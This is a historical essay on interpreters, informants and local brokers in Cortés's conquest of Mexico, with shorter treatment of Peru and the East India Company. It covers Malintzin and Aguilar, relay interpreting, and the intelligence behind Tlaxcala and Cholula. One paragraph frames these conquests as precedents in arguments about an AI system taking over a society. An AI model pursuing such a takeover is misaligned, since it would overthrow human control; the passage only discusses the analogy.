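# Interpreters, informants and local intelligence networks in colonial conquest

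## What did invaders need from local people besides soldiers?

Between the early sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries, a few European forces conquered states whose armies were many times larger than their own. Three of these conquests get most of the attention: the Spanish conquest of the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan who led the empire often called Aztec; the Spanish conquest of the Inca empire in Peru; and the expansion of the English, later British, East India Company ("the Company"), a trading corporation that came to rule most of India. Local soldiers did much of the fighting in all three. Local people also interpreted for the invaders, told them who ruled and who resented it, and brought them before rulers who had no particular reason to receive them. A go-between is anyone who carries words, information or offers between an invader and a local society, whether as interpreter,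 informant or broker.

### The conquests in outline

Hernán Cortés left Cuba for the Mexican coast in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. That November he entered Tenochtitlan as the guest of its ruler, Moctezuma, whom he soon took prisoner. The Mexica drove the Spaniards out in mid-1520, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés returned with tens of thousands of native allies, many from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state long at war with the Mexica, and took the city in August 1521 after a siege. By then smallpox, which had arrived with the Spaniards, had killed thousands of its people. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic as much weight in the outcome as Spanish arms and strategy.

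Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* puts his force at 168 men and 67 horses, but it dates the invasion to 1524, when Pizarro made only a first, failed voyage down the Pacific coast. He marched inland in 1532, into an empire where two brothers had just fought a war for the throne. At the town of Cajamarca he seized the winner, Atahualpa, who had about forty thousand men nearby and, according to the textbook, felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards collected a ransom in gold but executed him anyway in 1533. They took the Inca capital, Cuzco, that year with the help of local allies. Inca resistance in the mountains continued until 1572.

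The Company's expansion took sixty years and looks different in almost every respect. Its merchants had traded in India since the early seventeenth century. In 1757, at Plassey, Robert Clive defeated the nawab of Bengal (officially a governor, in practice the ruler) with about three thousand men, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps fifty thousand. Much of that army stood idle because Clive had a secret agreement with one of its commanders. The Company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, destroyed the power of the southern state of Mysore in 1799, took Delhi in 1803 and broke the Marathas, its last large rival south of the Punjab, in 1818. By then it had an army of some 200,000, overwhelmingly Indian, so only the European part of the force was small.

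Macmillan's chapter on the two empires summarizes historians' explanations for the Spanish victories as the boldness of the conquistadors, their firepower and horses, and divisions inside the empires. Invaders could use firepower and horses without understanding the country, but they could benefit from a division only once they had heard of it, could talk to the aggrieved party and could get that party to listen.

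### Language, information and access

Language here means the ability to interpret between the two sides. Information is what the invader learns about the place, such as who rules, who hates the ruler, where the road goes and whether there is water along it. Access is harder to define, but it covers introductions, knowledge of etiquette, and the credibility that makes a ruler take a stranger's offer seriously.

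Invaders needed local people to interpret, inform and make introductions, and an invented case shows how an approach could fail without any one of these. A captain with two hundred men camps below a walled town. He wants grain, and he would like the town's lord to stop paying tribute to the emperor and join him. In the first version, the lord's cousin comes to the camp to help. He knows all about the town's quarrels and could get the captain a seat at the lord's table, but nobody in the camp speaks his language. When he points at the bridge and shakes his head, meaning that it has collapsed, the captain concludes that it is unguarded. In the second version, the captain has a fluent interpreter from a distant province, and the lord agrees to receive them both. The interpreter accurately translates the captain's boast that he is the emperor's friend. Neither man knows that the emperor killed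 the lord's brother, and the lord shuts his gates. In the third version, the captain has the interpreter and knows about the brother, but he has nobody to vouch for him. He arrives without a gift, asks for the lord by name and proposes an alliance against the emperor in front of the emperor's tax collector. The lord might have agreed in private, but now he has to throw the captain out.

Columbus had trouble communicating within days of landing in the Caribbean in 1492. Ríos Castaño, in *Fictionalising interpreters*, recounts that he had brought an interpreter, Luis de Torres, whose Hebrew, Chaldean and Arabic were no use there. Martín Pinzón, one of Columbus's captains, nonetheless thought he had understood that Cuba was a city and that the king of that land was at war with the Grand Khan. Columbus seized islanders so that they would learn Spanish and tell him what the land contained. One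 of them, whom the Spaniards baptised Diego Colón, served on the second voyage as an interpreter, an informant and an advocate for his captors. Columbus's account has him reporting a region where all the people had tails, and nobody can now tell whether the mistake was his, his own informants' or the Spaniards'. He also told a Cuban chief about the cities, churches and bullfights he had seen in Castile. An interpreter like him could help only within a limited area. On the fourth voyage, to Central America, Columbus complained that villages close together had different languages and could not understand one another.

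It was normal for one man to do all of this. In *Fixers*, a study of the people who helped pilgrims, crusaders and merchants communicate around the medieval Mediterranean, Stahuljak (2024) argues that "interpreter" is the wrong word for them, because they were also guides, brokers, personal assistants and local informants, and language was only the medium of their work. She finds "go-between" inadequate too, because it can leave out the linguistic part. She cites Giorgio Gucci, a Florentine who crossed the desert to Mount Sinai in 1384 and complained that money stolen from his party had gone partly to the interpreter, partly to the camel drivers and partly to the robbers. Stahuljak reads the split as payment for passage, since the interpreter owed tribute in money or food each time the party crossed from one authority's territory into another's. She also cites a later pilgrim whose interpreter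 lost eight ducats to the sultan's soldiers. Ordinary theft would explain Gucci's story about as well, and pilgrims are not conquerors. But the eight ducats are hard to explain away, and they suggest that someone had to know whom to pay and be there to pay them.

In southern India, the word *dubash* literally meant a man of two languages. By the eighteenth century, Adams (2020) notes in *Brokers and Heads of the Malabars in 18th-century Pondicherry*, people also used it for an agent who negotiated purchases of merchandise. The council of Pondicherry, a French settlement, heard local residents through relay interpreting, in which two or more interpreters work in sequence through a third language. The resident usually spoke Tamil, an interpreter repeated the answer in Portuguese, and a French secretary who knew Portuguese wrote it down in French. An official who knew no Tamil relied entirely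 on the first interpreter.

The same person often supplied language, information and access, but invaders could replace each of these at a different speed. They could learn a language in a couple of years or make a captive learn theirs, and scouts could find a road, but they could hardly gain some kinds of standing in a society at all. Roque (2016), reviewing C. A. Bayly's *Empire and Information*, a history of British intelligence-gathering in north India, highlights Bayly's idea of "affective knowledge", which people gain by sharing a faith with others and marrying among them. Indian rulers had this knowledge, but the British who replaced them did not and had to work through people who did.

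### Who counts as a recruited insider

A recruited insider is a person from the invaded society, or a long-term resident of it, who provides the invader with language skills, information or access, whether willingly, for pay or under coercion. The definition is deliberately broad and includes some people who seem out of place in it.

An insider could also be a castaway compatriot. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard, had lived among the Maya of Yucatán for eight years after a shipwreck when Cortés found him. He counts as an insider because he had learned to speak Maya by living there, a skill no Spaniard newly arrived from Cuba could have offered.

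Local recruits include captives, although "recruited" is an uncomfortable word for people who did not volunteer, such as the islanders whom Columbus seized or a villager whom soldiers grab, question about the next river crossing and release. An invader may well trust a coerced answer less, but it still comes from a local person.

Allied lords are the hardest to classify. A lord who sends five thousand men is supplying soldiers, which is a different kind of help. If he also explains which of his neighbours will fight and sends a nephew ahead to arrange a friendly reception, he is acting as an insider too. But he has his own war to win, so it may be unclear whether the invaders recruited him or he recruited them.

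The most innocuous local help came from paid clerks. A *munshi*, an Indian secretary skilled in Persian letters and court manners, might draw a salary from the Company for decades without betraying anybody. He largely provided access, by writing letters that did not insult the princes who opened them. European traders had bought such help long before they conquered much. In *Merchants, Mediators and Mannerly Conduct*, Good (2023) describes the trading companies of the Indian Ocean as reliant on the advice and service of non-European agents, brokers and translators. His study covers the Company in the western part of that ocean between 1700 and 1750.

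Local intelligence excludes what invaders learned from their own scouts, what they saw for themselves, reports from earlier expeditions, and captured letters that their own men could read. A captured letter counts if they needed a munshi to read it.

### Carriers, dealers and chroniclers

The most useful scheme for classifying these people comes from *Go-betweens and the Colonization of Brazil* (Metcalf, 2006), which covers the first century of Portuguese settlement. The book treats famous interpreters such as Cortés's Malintzin as a handful among many thousands who did such work, intentionally or otherwise. *Os papéis dos intermediários na colonização do Brasil* (Metcalf, 2019) outlines the scheme for Portuguese readers. Physical or biological go-betweens, a category that includes people who never spoke to the other side, carried diseases new to Brazil, animals, seeds and plants in their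 bodies and ships. Transactional go-betweens were translators and dealers, and Metcalf thinks their command of languages and customs gave some of them extraordinary power in certain situations. Representational go-betweens wrote, drew and mapped, and so shaped how others saw a people or a place.

Recruited insiders who supply language, information and access are nearly all transactional go-betweens in Metcalf's sense. Her other categories also matter here, even outside Brazil. The sick Spaniard or servant who brought smallpox to Mexico was a physical go-between, and the epidemic makes it harder to judge how much the invaders needed local knowledge, since an invader facing a stricken city can succeed while knowing less. Nearly all the surviving evidence about transactional go-betweens comes from representational ones, many of whom had reasons to leave them out. Ríos Castaño attributes the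 obscurity of most interpreters to a reluctance to admit a third party into scenes that were supposed to belong to great men. She suggests that low status also contributed, since most interpreters were servants, slaves, members of lower castes, or women.

### Tracing what the invader knew

Some writers on artificial intelligence treat these conquests as precedents. They argue that if a few hundred men with a modest edge, starting with very little data about the country, could take an empire, a capable AI system might take over a much larger society. One reply is that the conquerors had local people to interpret, inform and vouch for them, and that an AI without such insiders would lack what made conquest by small forces possible.

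The reply depends on a claim about where the conquerors' knowledge came from. We can check that claim by looking at each decisive choice, such as taking one road over another, seizing a ruler or backing a claimant to a throne, and asking what the invader knew, who told him, and whether he could have learned it another way.

In November 1492, Columbus sent a party inland in Cuba to look for a great king. He believed such a king existed because he and Pinzón had read that into the islanders' signs. The party consisted of Torres, another Spaniard and two islanders, one from Guanahani, where Columbus had first landed, and one from the houses nearby. They found a village of some fifty houses. The islanders may well have eased the journey and the welcome, but once the Spaniards were there, they only had to look to settle whether there was a city. Looking could not have shown them which of the island's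 chiefs were on bad terms with each other, which is often more valuable for a conqueror to know.

The last part of the test is hard because it concerns something that did not happen. An invader who could have replaced a particular interpreter with another captive may still have needed an interpreter, so showing that Malintzin or anyone else was replaceable does not show that invaders could have done without insiders. Better evidence comes from comparison: places where an invader tried and failed to recruit local people, facts he got from two people who had not talked to each other, or choices he made before any local person had told him anything. Because chroniclers left out so much, a conqueror's letter that names no informant is weak evidence that he had none.

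## How did Cortés come to speak with Nahuatl rulers?

### Captives, a castaway and twenty women

Cortés left Cuba with interpreters kidnapped on earlier Spanish voyages. At Cozumel, an island off Yucatán, the inhabitants fled before he landed. According to Memórica's *De Cozumel a Cempoala*, a Mexican government history page, they came home after he had an interpreter tell them that he meant no harm and wanted them to accept the Spanish crown as their lord. His Maya-speaking captive, Melchor, ran away a few weeks later in Tabasco.

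By then Cortés had found a better interpreter, Jerónimo de Aguilar. Nancy Fitch (2004), who compiled sources on the conquest for the American Historical Association, writes that Cortés heard local people use Spanish and concluded that Spaniards must be living among them. He sent for two shipwreck survivors. Gonzalo Guerrero, who had married, had three sons and wore tattoos on his face, stayed where he was. Aguilar came to Cortés, dressed as an Indian.

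Most of the surviving detail about these weeks comes from Bernal Díaz del Castillo's *Personal Account* and other parts of the history he wrote decades after serving under Cortés. In his account, Cortés questioned Aguilar about the country and its towns, and Aguilar replied that he had been a slave and knew only about chopping wood, drawing water and digging fields. He had once gone four leagues from home, carrying a load too heavy for him, and had fallen ill. He understood that there were a great many towns. After eight years among the Maya, Aguilar spoke their language but had almost no political information.

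In March 1519 the expedition defeated the people of Potonchán, a Chontal Maya town in Tabasco. The chiefs brought gold ornaments, cloth and twenty enslaved women. Cortés asked the chiefs through Aguilar where the gold came from, and they pointed towards the sunset and said "Culua" and "Mexico", which meant nothing to the Spaniards. Cortés then sent for Francisco, a captive from the previous year's voyage who spoke Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. Francisco knew no Maya and apparently very little Spanish. He indicated by signs that Culua was far away, and he too kept repeating "Mexico".

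So the Spaniards already had a Nahuatl speaker and a man who could translate between Maya and Spanish, but the two had no language in common. According to Díaz del Castillo, the chiefs had handed over the twenty women just before this conversation, and one of them spoke both Nahuatl and Maya, but nobody seems to have asked the women what languages they knew. Aguilar interpreted a friar's sermon to them, the Spaniards baptised them, and Cortés gave one to each of his captains. The woman who spoke both languages, whom the Spaniards had baptised Marina, went to Alonso Hernández Puertocarrero. Cortés would probably have kept her for himself if he had known she could speak both.

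### Malintzin's languages

Nahuatl speakers called Marina "Malintzin". *La Malinche* (Samuels, 2025), an encyclopedia article that draws on the historian Camilla Townsend, explains that Nahuatl had no "r", so Marina became Malina, and people added the respectful ending -tzin. Spaniards heard Malintzin as Malinche.

She came from the region of Coatzacoalcos, on the Gulf coast between the Nahuatl-speaking highlands and the Maya lowlands. Her early life is less certain. In Díaz del Castillo's chapter on her, which Fitch translated and annotated, she is a chief's heiress. After her father died, her mother remarried and had a son, and the couple gave the girl away by night and passed off a slave's dead child as her. In Samuels's account, she had a noble father and a low-ranking mother, and traders exchanged her for beans or bolts of cloth at the port of Xicallanco before she ended up in Potonchán.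 In both accounts, she was a Nahuatl-speaking girl enslaved among Maya speakers, which is how she learned Maya.

Townsend's biography *Malintzin's Choices* (2006) uses court records to establish where Malintzin came from. Witnesses who had known her swore in three separate legal proceedings that she came from Coatzacoalcos, and because the proceedings had such different purposes, the witnesses are unlikely to have shared a motive for lying. Evidence about her rank is weaker. Diego de Ordás, one of Cortés's captains, testified that noble families in Coatzacoalcos received her as a peer, but he was trying to get her son into a Spanish military order at the time. Townsend still finds his wording believable. Fitch's *Malinche* is more skeptical that she was noble, because both Spaniards and Mexica may have needed to imagine a woman in her position as an aristocrat.

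Malintzin and Aguilar may not have spoken quite the same Maya language. Aguilar had learned Yucatec, while the people of Potonchán spoke Chontal, which is related but distinct. Díaz del Castillo thought the two languages were identical and that the interpreters understood each other clearly. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a Tlaxcalan chronicler who grew up among people who had known Malintzin, credited her with the language of Cozumel, which was Yucatec, so she may have been able to speak to Aguilar in the language he had learned. Otherwise, each had to make sense of a related language, at least in the early months.

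### One question, four translations

The ships reached San Juan de Ulúa, near modern Veracruz, on Holy Thursday. People there spoke Nahuatl, which Aguilar could not understand. It is unclear whether Malintzin came forward or the Spaniards overheard her talking. In a talk that Nevarez reported for a Texas newspaper, Townsend suggested that Malintzin was perhaps seventeen. Townsend imagined Cortés telling her that he had heard her speaking to the local people. Samuels writes that Cortés promised her "more than her liberty" if she helped him find and speak to Moctezuma.

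A scene in the Florentine Codex gives an idea of the interpreters' work. Nahua writers and artists produced this illustrated history under the friar Bernardino de Sahagún, and the manuscript dates from 1577. It has a Nahuatl text beside Sahagún's Spanish version, and James Lockhart translated both into English in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 09*. In this chapter, the Spaniards keep asking about Moctezuma and want to know whether he is a youth, a mature man, an old man who is still able, or white-haired. The answer is that he is a mature man, slim and rather thin.

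The Nahua writers do not describe how the question reached the people who answered it, but in the first months it must have gone through relay interpreting. Cortés asked Aguilar in Spanish, Aguilar asked Malintzin in Maya, and she asked the question in Nahuatl. The reply came back through the same two interpreters in reverse order, so one question and its answer took four translations. Cortés understood only what he and Aguilar said to each other.

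A description of a man's age and build would probably survive this chain of interpreters, but other subjects were much riskier. Aguilar had learned his Maya as a field slave, and Cortés now wanted him to explain emperors, vassalage and the Christian God. Suppose Cortés said that his king wished to take Moctezuma under his protection, which to a Spaniard implied that Moctezuma would become a subject. Aguilar might know only the Maya for "help" or "look after". Malintzin would then translate him accurately and tell the envoys that a distant lord was offering to help. The envoys could accept with thanks, and Cortés would hear that they had submitted. This could happen without anyone lying or making a mistake that the others could catch, since Aguilar could not check her Nahuatl and she could not yet check his Spanish.

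The chain of interpreters was longer further up the coast, where the Totonacs, whose main town was Cempoala, spoke a language unrelated to Nahuatl or Maya. Muñoz Camargo lists Malintzin's languages as Nahuatl, Maya and Popoluca, which was spoken around her birthplace, so somebody on the Totonac side probably had to translate between Totonac and Nahuatl. Cortés's offer of protection would then pass from Spanish to Maya to Nahuatl to Totonac, and the ruler's answer would come back the same way, making six translations in all. If each translation preserved nine details in ten, just over half would survive all six, compared with about two-thirds after the four needed with a Nahuatl speaker. These figures are only illustrative, because an interpreter who is unsure can ask again, but each extra person made asking slower.

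Malintzin could also tell Cortés about things that nobody had asked her to translate. *Diaz del Castillo Reports on Usefulness of Dona Marina*, another extract from the history, describes messengers from Moctezuma arriving among the people of a ruler whom the Spaniards called the fat cacique, or chief. The local chiefs became agitated, and when Cortés asked both interpreters why, Malintzin, who had understood everything, explained. Moctezuma's messengers presumably spoke Nahuatl, so she could follow them directly even if she missed some of the Totonac.

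### Speaking like a noble

A Nahua ruler was called a *tlatoani*, "he who speaks", as Wood notes in a review of Townsend's biography. Nobles addressed one another in a register with its own grammar, and Samuels, following Townsend, thinks that Malintzin's command of it made her unusually able to convey Spanish messages. Someone who knew only everyday Nahuatl could have asked a ruler for food or directions, but Malintzin could also address him as his own nobles did and recognise when he was merely being polite.

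Moctezuma's welcome to Cortés in November 1519 shows how much depended on interpretation. The speech in Lockhart's *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 16* was reconstructed decades later, so it is poor evidence of Moctezuma's exact words but good evidence of how Nahuas thought a ruler should greet an important visitor. In it, Moctezuma tells Cortés that he has come to his own city and to the seat of authority that Moctezuma has been keeping for him. The Nahuatl for "your city" is two words meaning "your water, your hill", and the seat of authority is "your mat, your seat". All four words carry the ending -tzin, which people also added to Marina's name. Moctezuma also calls himself a poor vassal.

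Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), argues that lordly Nahuatl could require a speaker to say the opposite of what he meant, so a literal translation might turn a show of superiority into a surrender. Cortés told his king that Moctezuma had acknowledged Spanish authority. But a translation error may have had little to do with this, because Cortés had strong reasons to say so whatever he heard: the claim made later resistance look like rebellion.

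The meaning changes between the two columns of the codex, even without a chain of interpreters. In the Nahuatl, past rulers foretold that the visitor would come to *acquaint himself* with his city and sit on his seat. In Sahagún's Spanish, they foretold that he would come to *rule these realms*. Sahagún had studied Nahuatl for decades and could take as long as he liked over a sentence, whereas Malintzin had to translate a formal speech as soon as it ended, in front of Moctezuma and a line of great lords. Díaz del Castillo remembered that everyone but the four kinsmen supporting Moctezuma kept their eyes on the ground.

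The Nahua writers were equally struck by Spanish. They describe Cortés replying to Malintzin in a "babbling tongue", but give his answer in clear Nahuatl, presumably as they imagined she would have put it. In it, he tells Moctezuma to be at ease and not to be afraid.

### When Aguilar dropped out

Malintzin eventually learned Spanish and began to translate without Aguilar. Fitch says that she learned quickly and soon replaced him, and Samuels puts the change within weeks or months. The best dated evidence suggests that it took months. Cortés finished his *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* on 30 October 1520. In the passage reprinted in Macmillan's *Thinking Like a Historian*, he explains how he heard of a planned attack at Cholula in October 1519. A local woman told Malintzin, who told Aguilar, "and he informed me". Six months after leaving Potonchán, Cortés was still using both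 interpreters, at least for a message that had to be accurate.

The meeting with Moctezuma came only a few weeks later. Díaz del Castillo has Cortés speaking through Marina, and the Nahua writers also mention only her. They had little reason to mention Aguilar, since Moctezuma and his nobles would have been listening to her even if Aguilar was beside her, translating Cortés's words into Maya. Wood and Haskett-Wood, in *Malintzin (FCbk12f13v)*, describe a drawing in the codex that shows her standing between a seated Cortés and two Nahua men, also without Aguilar. The artist was working more than fifty years after the event and may simply have left him out.

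Marina had certainly stopped needing Aguilar by the march to Honduras in 1524–26. In a later letter, excerpted in the American Historical Association's *Conqueror of Mexico*, Cortés tells a local lord who doubts his story to ask the interpreter he is speaking to, "Marina, who traveled always in my company". She then confirms it to the lord herself. She probably took over from Aguilar gradually. She would have understood much of what Cortés said before she trusted herself to translate it, and during that time she could check Aguilar's Maya against the Spanish she had just heard.

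### What the sources allow

Nothing that Malintzin wrote or dictated survives. The Center for History and New Media, which published a collection of sources about her, counts two mentions of her in Cortés's letters to the king, one in the passage about the Honduras march and one in the passage about Cholula. *Letter, Hernán Cortés* notes that the Cholula passage does not name her and calls her only the tongue, an Indian woman of this land. Townsend thinks Cortés did not want people to realise he could not have succeeded without her, though he was willing to name Aguilar, a Spaniard.

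Díaz del Castillo gives Malintzin far more credit, writing that without her the Spaniards could not have understood the language of Mexico, and that Indians throughout New Spain obeyed her. He had known her, and he says he met her mother and half-brother. But he was writing partly to correct other historians, and he compares her forgiveness of her family to the story of Joseph in Egypt, so that story may have shaped his account. He also infers her nobility from her appearance.

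Nahua sources give Malintzin a larger part. Macmillan's *Individuals in Society* reports that the earliest known images show her interpreting between Cortés and Xicotencatl, a lord of Tlaxcala. In Lockhart's *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 18*, she stands on a palace roof and calls on the Mexica nobles to bring food and water to the Spaniards. In Sahagún's Spanish column, Cortés gives the order through her. The Nahuatl column does not mention him, so it is unclear from that version whether she was translating or speaking on her own initiative.

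Most accounts date Malintzin's death to between 1527 and 1529, but Fitch prefers 1551–52, based on her children's letters. A 1542 file from her daughter's inheritance case fits the earlier dates better.

Townsend fills the gaps with what she can learn about people in similar positions. Rutgers' *Two lovers of language meet across the centuries* quotes her calling the biography "a book about contexts", and she drew on Nahuatl documents, though all of them date from after Malintzin's death. Townsend portrays a girl whose owners had passed her on at least twice, and who found one way out of being a captain's concubine and took it. The Mexica were the enemies of Malintzin's people, so Townsend thinks nobody around Malintzin would have expected loyalty to Moctezuma. Mexicans began calling her a traitor only much later. This account of her options is plausible, but we can't learn from it what she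 thought of them.

Townsend's claim that the Spaniards would have failed without Malintzin is harder to judge. Nahuatl and Maya speakers traded with each other at Xicallanco, including in slaves, so other people must have known both languages. Cortés could also have waited for Francisco to learn Spanish. But finding another bilingual would have taken time, and one who could address a ruler properly would have been much rarer than one who could manage everyday conversation. According to Samuels, Malintzin was still the main channel between the Spaniards and the local population by mid-1524, and was training other translators.

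## What did Cortés learn about Mexican politics, and from whom?

Most of the evidence about Cortés's informants on the march inland comes from his second letter to the king. He finished it a few months after the Mexica drove him out of Tenochtitlan, and warns that he lost all his papers in the disaster, including the official records of his dealings with the inhabitants. So he was recalling conversations up to fourteen months old. He had also defied the governor of Cuba and needed the king to approve of the result. The letter is still the best place to start, because Cortés usually identifies who told him something and includes advice that went wrong.

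### Complaints at Cempoala

By July 1519, people on the coast had told Cortés about a great lord named Moctezuma who lived ninety or a hundred leagues away. Cortés recalled promising the king that month to take Moctezuma dead or alive, or make him a subject of the crown. He set that goal before he knew much about who supported Moctezuma.

The Totonacs of Cempoala told Cortés that Moctezuma had recently subdued them by force and that he took their sons to sacrifice to his idols. Cortés also mentions "many other complaints", which presumably included tribute. The Mexica usually taxed their subjects and otherwise left them mostly alone, according to Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. The Totonacs were asking for protection, so they had good reason to describe Mexica rule at its worst, but they resented it enough to send several hundred men with Cortés.

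Cortés left for the interior in mid-August with three hundred foot soldiers and fifteen horsemen. He also took several leading Cempoalans as hostages to protect the 150 Spaniards he was leaving at Veracruz, and they became his political advisers.

In Lockhart's translation, the Nahua account in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 10* describes a Cempoalan called Tlacochcalcatl who interpreted for the Spaniards, planned their route and led them along it. An earlier expedition had carried him off, and Sahagún's Spanish column adds that he knew some Spanish. He resembles Francisco, the Nahuatl-speaking captive from the previous year's voyage. But *tlacochcalcatl* is also a Mexica military title, so the writers may not have known his name. Cortés does not mention him in his account of the march.

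Cortés also asked questions along the way, but the answers were not always better than what people volunteered. In one valley he asked the local lord whether he was a subject of Moctezuma. The lord seemed astonished and asked who was not, although the Tlaxcalans, a few days further on, were not Moctezuma's subjects. The Cempoalans told Cortés that Tlaxcala was their ally and Moctezuma's deadly enemy, and urged him to join forces with it. He sent four Cempoalans ahead as messengers and waited eight days, but none came back.

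At the Tlaxcalan border, Cortés reached a dry-stone wall about nine feet high and twenty feet thick. The people of the valley begged him not to go through it, because the Tlaxcalans might harm him, and offered to guide him to Moctezuma without leaving Moctezuma's lands. The Cempoalans said that this was a trick to keep him from a useful friendship with the Tlaxcalans, and that Moctezuma's people would lead him somewhere he could not escape. Cortés couldn't check either story, and he says he followed the Cempoalans because he had formed a better opinion of them.

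Cortés's informants were right that Tlaxcala hated Moctezuma but wrong that it would welcome the Spaniards. Cortés was fighting within four leagues of the wall on its border. In *Xicotencatl*, a reassessment of the Tlaxcalan army's commander, Hassig writes that the battles reduced the Spaniards to about 250 men and ten wounded horses. He thinks they would certainly have lost if Tlaxcala's rulers had not decided to make peace.

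The Cempoalans may not be entirely to blame for this. Cortés says he called out to fifteen armed men that they had nothing to fear, and that they attacked him. In Hassig's account, the Tlaxcalans had put a small party in the Spaniards' path, perhaps to see how they would react, and the Spaniards tried to seize the party and rode into an ambush.

### What the Tlaxcalans told him

During the fighting, about fifty Tlaxcalans brought food to the Spanish camp and looked closely at the ways in and out. The Cempoalans told Cortés they were spies. He took one aside with the interpreters and threatened him until he said that Xicotencatl was waiting behind the hills to attack that night, when the Spaniards' horses and guns would be less frightening. Cortés then questioned six or seven others, who all told the same story. He had his men cut off the hands of all fifty and sent them back. After dark,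 Xicotencatl's troops came down two valleys towards the camp, and Cortés drove them off with his cavalry.

The warning of the attack was the best-tested intelligence in the letter. The Cempoalans raised the suspicion unprompted, Cortés forced the details out of men he questioned separately, and the attack came when those men had said it would. A Spanish sentry might have noticed visitors studying the huts but could not have learned the plan by watching them.

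When the Tlaxcalans made peace, they told Cortés that they had never had a master, but that Moctezuma and his ancestors had hemmed them in so tightly that they had no salt or cotton. Cortés compared their government to that of Venice, Genoa or Pisa because no one man held supreme power. Hassig describes four provinces with four kings, and two rival houses that mattered. Maxixcatl's province had the main market, Xicotencatl's father ruled the province that controlled the army, and the two houses disagreed about how to treat the Spaniards. Cortés calls Maxixcatl the most important person in Tlaxcala, and Xicotencatl had wanted to keep fighting, so Cortés probably heard about Tlaxcalan politics mainly from the side that wanted him there.

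Envoys from Moctezuma had also been in the Spanish camp for much of the war. According to Cortés, they offered a yearly payment of gold, silver, slaves and cloth, and asked him not to visit Moctezuma's lands. He says Moctezuma wanted to become a subject of the king, but a ruler might well make the same offer to buy off a dangerous stranger.

Moctezuma's envoys told Cortés that the Tlaxcalans were only pretending to be friends so that they could betray him. The Tlaxcalans said that Moctezuma's men were traitors who had conquered everyone by deceit. Cortés was delighted. He thanked each side in private and let each believe that he trusted it more than the other, and he quoted to the king of Spain the Gospel verse about a kingdom divided against itself. He had learned that the two powers were unlikely to combine against him, without having to work out who was lying.

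### The warning about Cholula

In October, Moctezuma's envoys proposed that Cortés wait for their ruler's answer in Cholula, a great pilgrimage city six leagues from Tlaxcala and now allied with the Mexica. The Tlaxcalans warned him not to go. They said that Moctezuma had stationed fifty thousand men nearby, and that the Cholulans had blocked the main road, dug pits with hidden stakes on a new one to cripple the horses, and piled stones on their roofs. As proof, they pointed out that no Cholulan noble had come to see him, though they lived so close.

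Cortés sent for the city's nobles. When two or three minor figures arrived, the Tlaxcalans called it a farce, so he gave the city three days to send its leaders or be treated as rebels. Most came the next day and said they had stayed away because the Tlaxcalans were their enemies and had surely slandered them. Cortés decided to go to the city, partly to avoid looking weak and partly because he expected to communicate more easily with Moctezuma from there.

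The Spaniards already had some first-hand knowledge of Cholula. *Morir de mala muerte* (Bautista y Lugo 2019), an essay on the massacre and the trial that followed, describes Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia and Pedro de Alvarado passing through the city in late September, after Cortés sent them to take presents to Moctezuma and look over the road. They never entered Tenochtitlan, and Moctezuma's messengers, who travelled with them, chose what they saw.

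On the way into Cholula, Cortés saw a blocked road with a new one beside it, some pits ("though not many"), obstructed streets, and stones on the roofs. The Tlaxcalans had told him to expect all of this. But they had also marched to the city with him, and he kept five or six thousand of them when he sent the rest home. The Cholulans might well have blocked their streets and piled up stones to defend themselves against the Tlaxcalans.

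A Cholulan woman then warned Malintzin that a large Mexica force was close by, that the inhabitants had moved out their wives, children and clothes, and that Malintzin would be safe if she left with the woman. Aguilar passed this on to Cortés, who questioned a man from the city in private. The man confirmed it. Cortés shut the nobles in a room and signalled his men to attack, and by his own count they killed more than three thousand people in two hours.

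In Díaz del Castillo's account, *An Old Woman Warns Doña Marina of the Plot*, a chapter translated for the American Historical Association in 2004, Malintzin skillfully interrogates the woman who gives her the tip. The woman is a captain's wife who wants Malintzin to marry her son. Malintzin pretends to agree and says she has too many clothes and gold jewels to carry by herself. She keeps the woman talking, asking how the attack will happen, when it was planned, and how the woman knows about it if it is such a secret. The woman answers that her husband told her, and that the Mexica had sent him a gilded drum three days earlier. Malintzin then goes to Cortés, who has already heard the same story from two priests.

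Some details are doubtful. Díaz del Castillo writes that Aguilar told the two priests to go home, but Aguilar could not have done this without Malintzin. Díaz del Castillo also says that the Cholulans brought more warriors to the courtyard than the Spaniards had asked for, which means the Spaniards had asked for some. Bautista y Lugo explains that Cortés had requested several thousand men to carry his baggage. Cortés tells the king only that a crowd had gathered near his quarters.

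The report of fifty thousand Mexica soldiers is just as hard to accept. The captured nobles told Cortés that Moctezuma was supposed to have them waiting a league and a half away, yet Cortés fought in the city for five hours and never mentions their arrival. Moctezuma's envoys later conceded that troops from a nearby garrison had moved, supposedly without his orders, but Cortés is our only source for that admission too.

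### Who was using whom?

In the Nahua account, *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 11* (Lockhart's translation), the Tlaxcalans tell the Spaniards that the Cholulans are evil and friends of the Mexica, and persuade the Spaniards to kill them. The Cholulans gather in the temple courtyard without weapons of war and with no thought of fighting, and the Spaniards and their allies block the exits.

In Sahagún's Spanish column, the Tlaxcalans also speak ill of the Cholulans, but the Spaniards have their own motive. The Cholulans receive them "with neither war nor peace", and the Spaniards suspect treason and take offence at being ignored. Neither version mentions a woman, a drum or a hidden army. But Sahagún writes of the people "here in Mexico", and the Mexica had their own reasons to blame Tlaxcala.

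Tlaxcala's version is no more reliable. An editorial note to Muñoz Camargo's *What Happened in Cholula* calls his account a very biased secondary source, because he was born ten years after the massacre, married into the Tlaxcalan nobility and wrote at the end of the sixteenth century.

Spaniards who had been there disagreed as well. In 1529, Cortés's enemies brought charges against him at a judicial review of his conduct in office. Their leader on this point was Vázquez de Tapia, one of the two men who had scouted the road. He and the other accusers said the rumours of an ambush were false, because the Cholulans had received the Spaniards in peace and given them plenty of food. They put the dead at twenty thousand. In 1534, Cortés produced 26 witnesses who supported the story of a plot. Bautista y Lugo notes that several were Cortés's relatives and allies, and that the most famous witness,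 the friar Motolinía, did not reach Mexico until 1524. The court never passed sentence.

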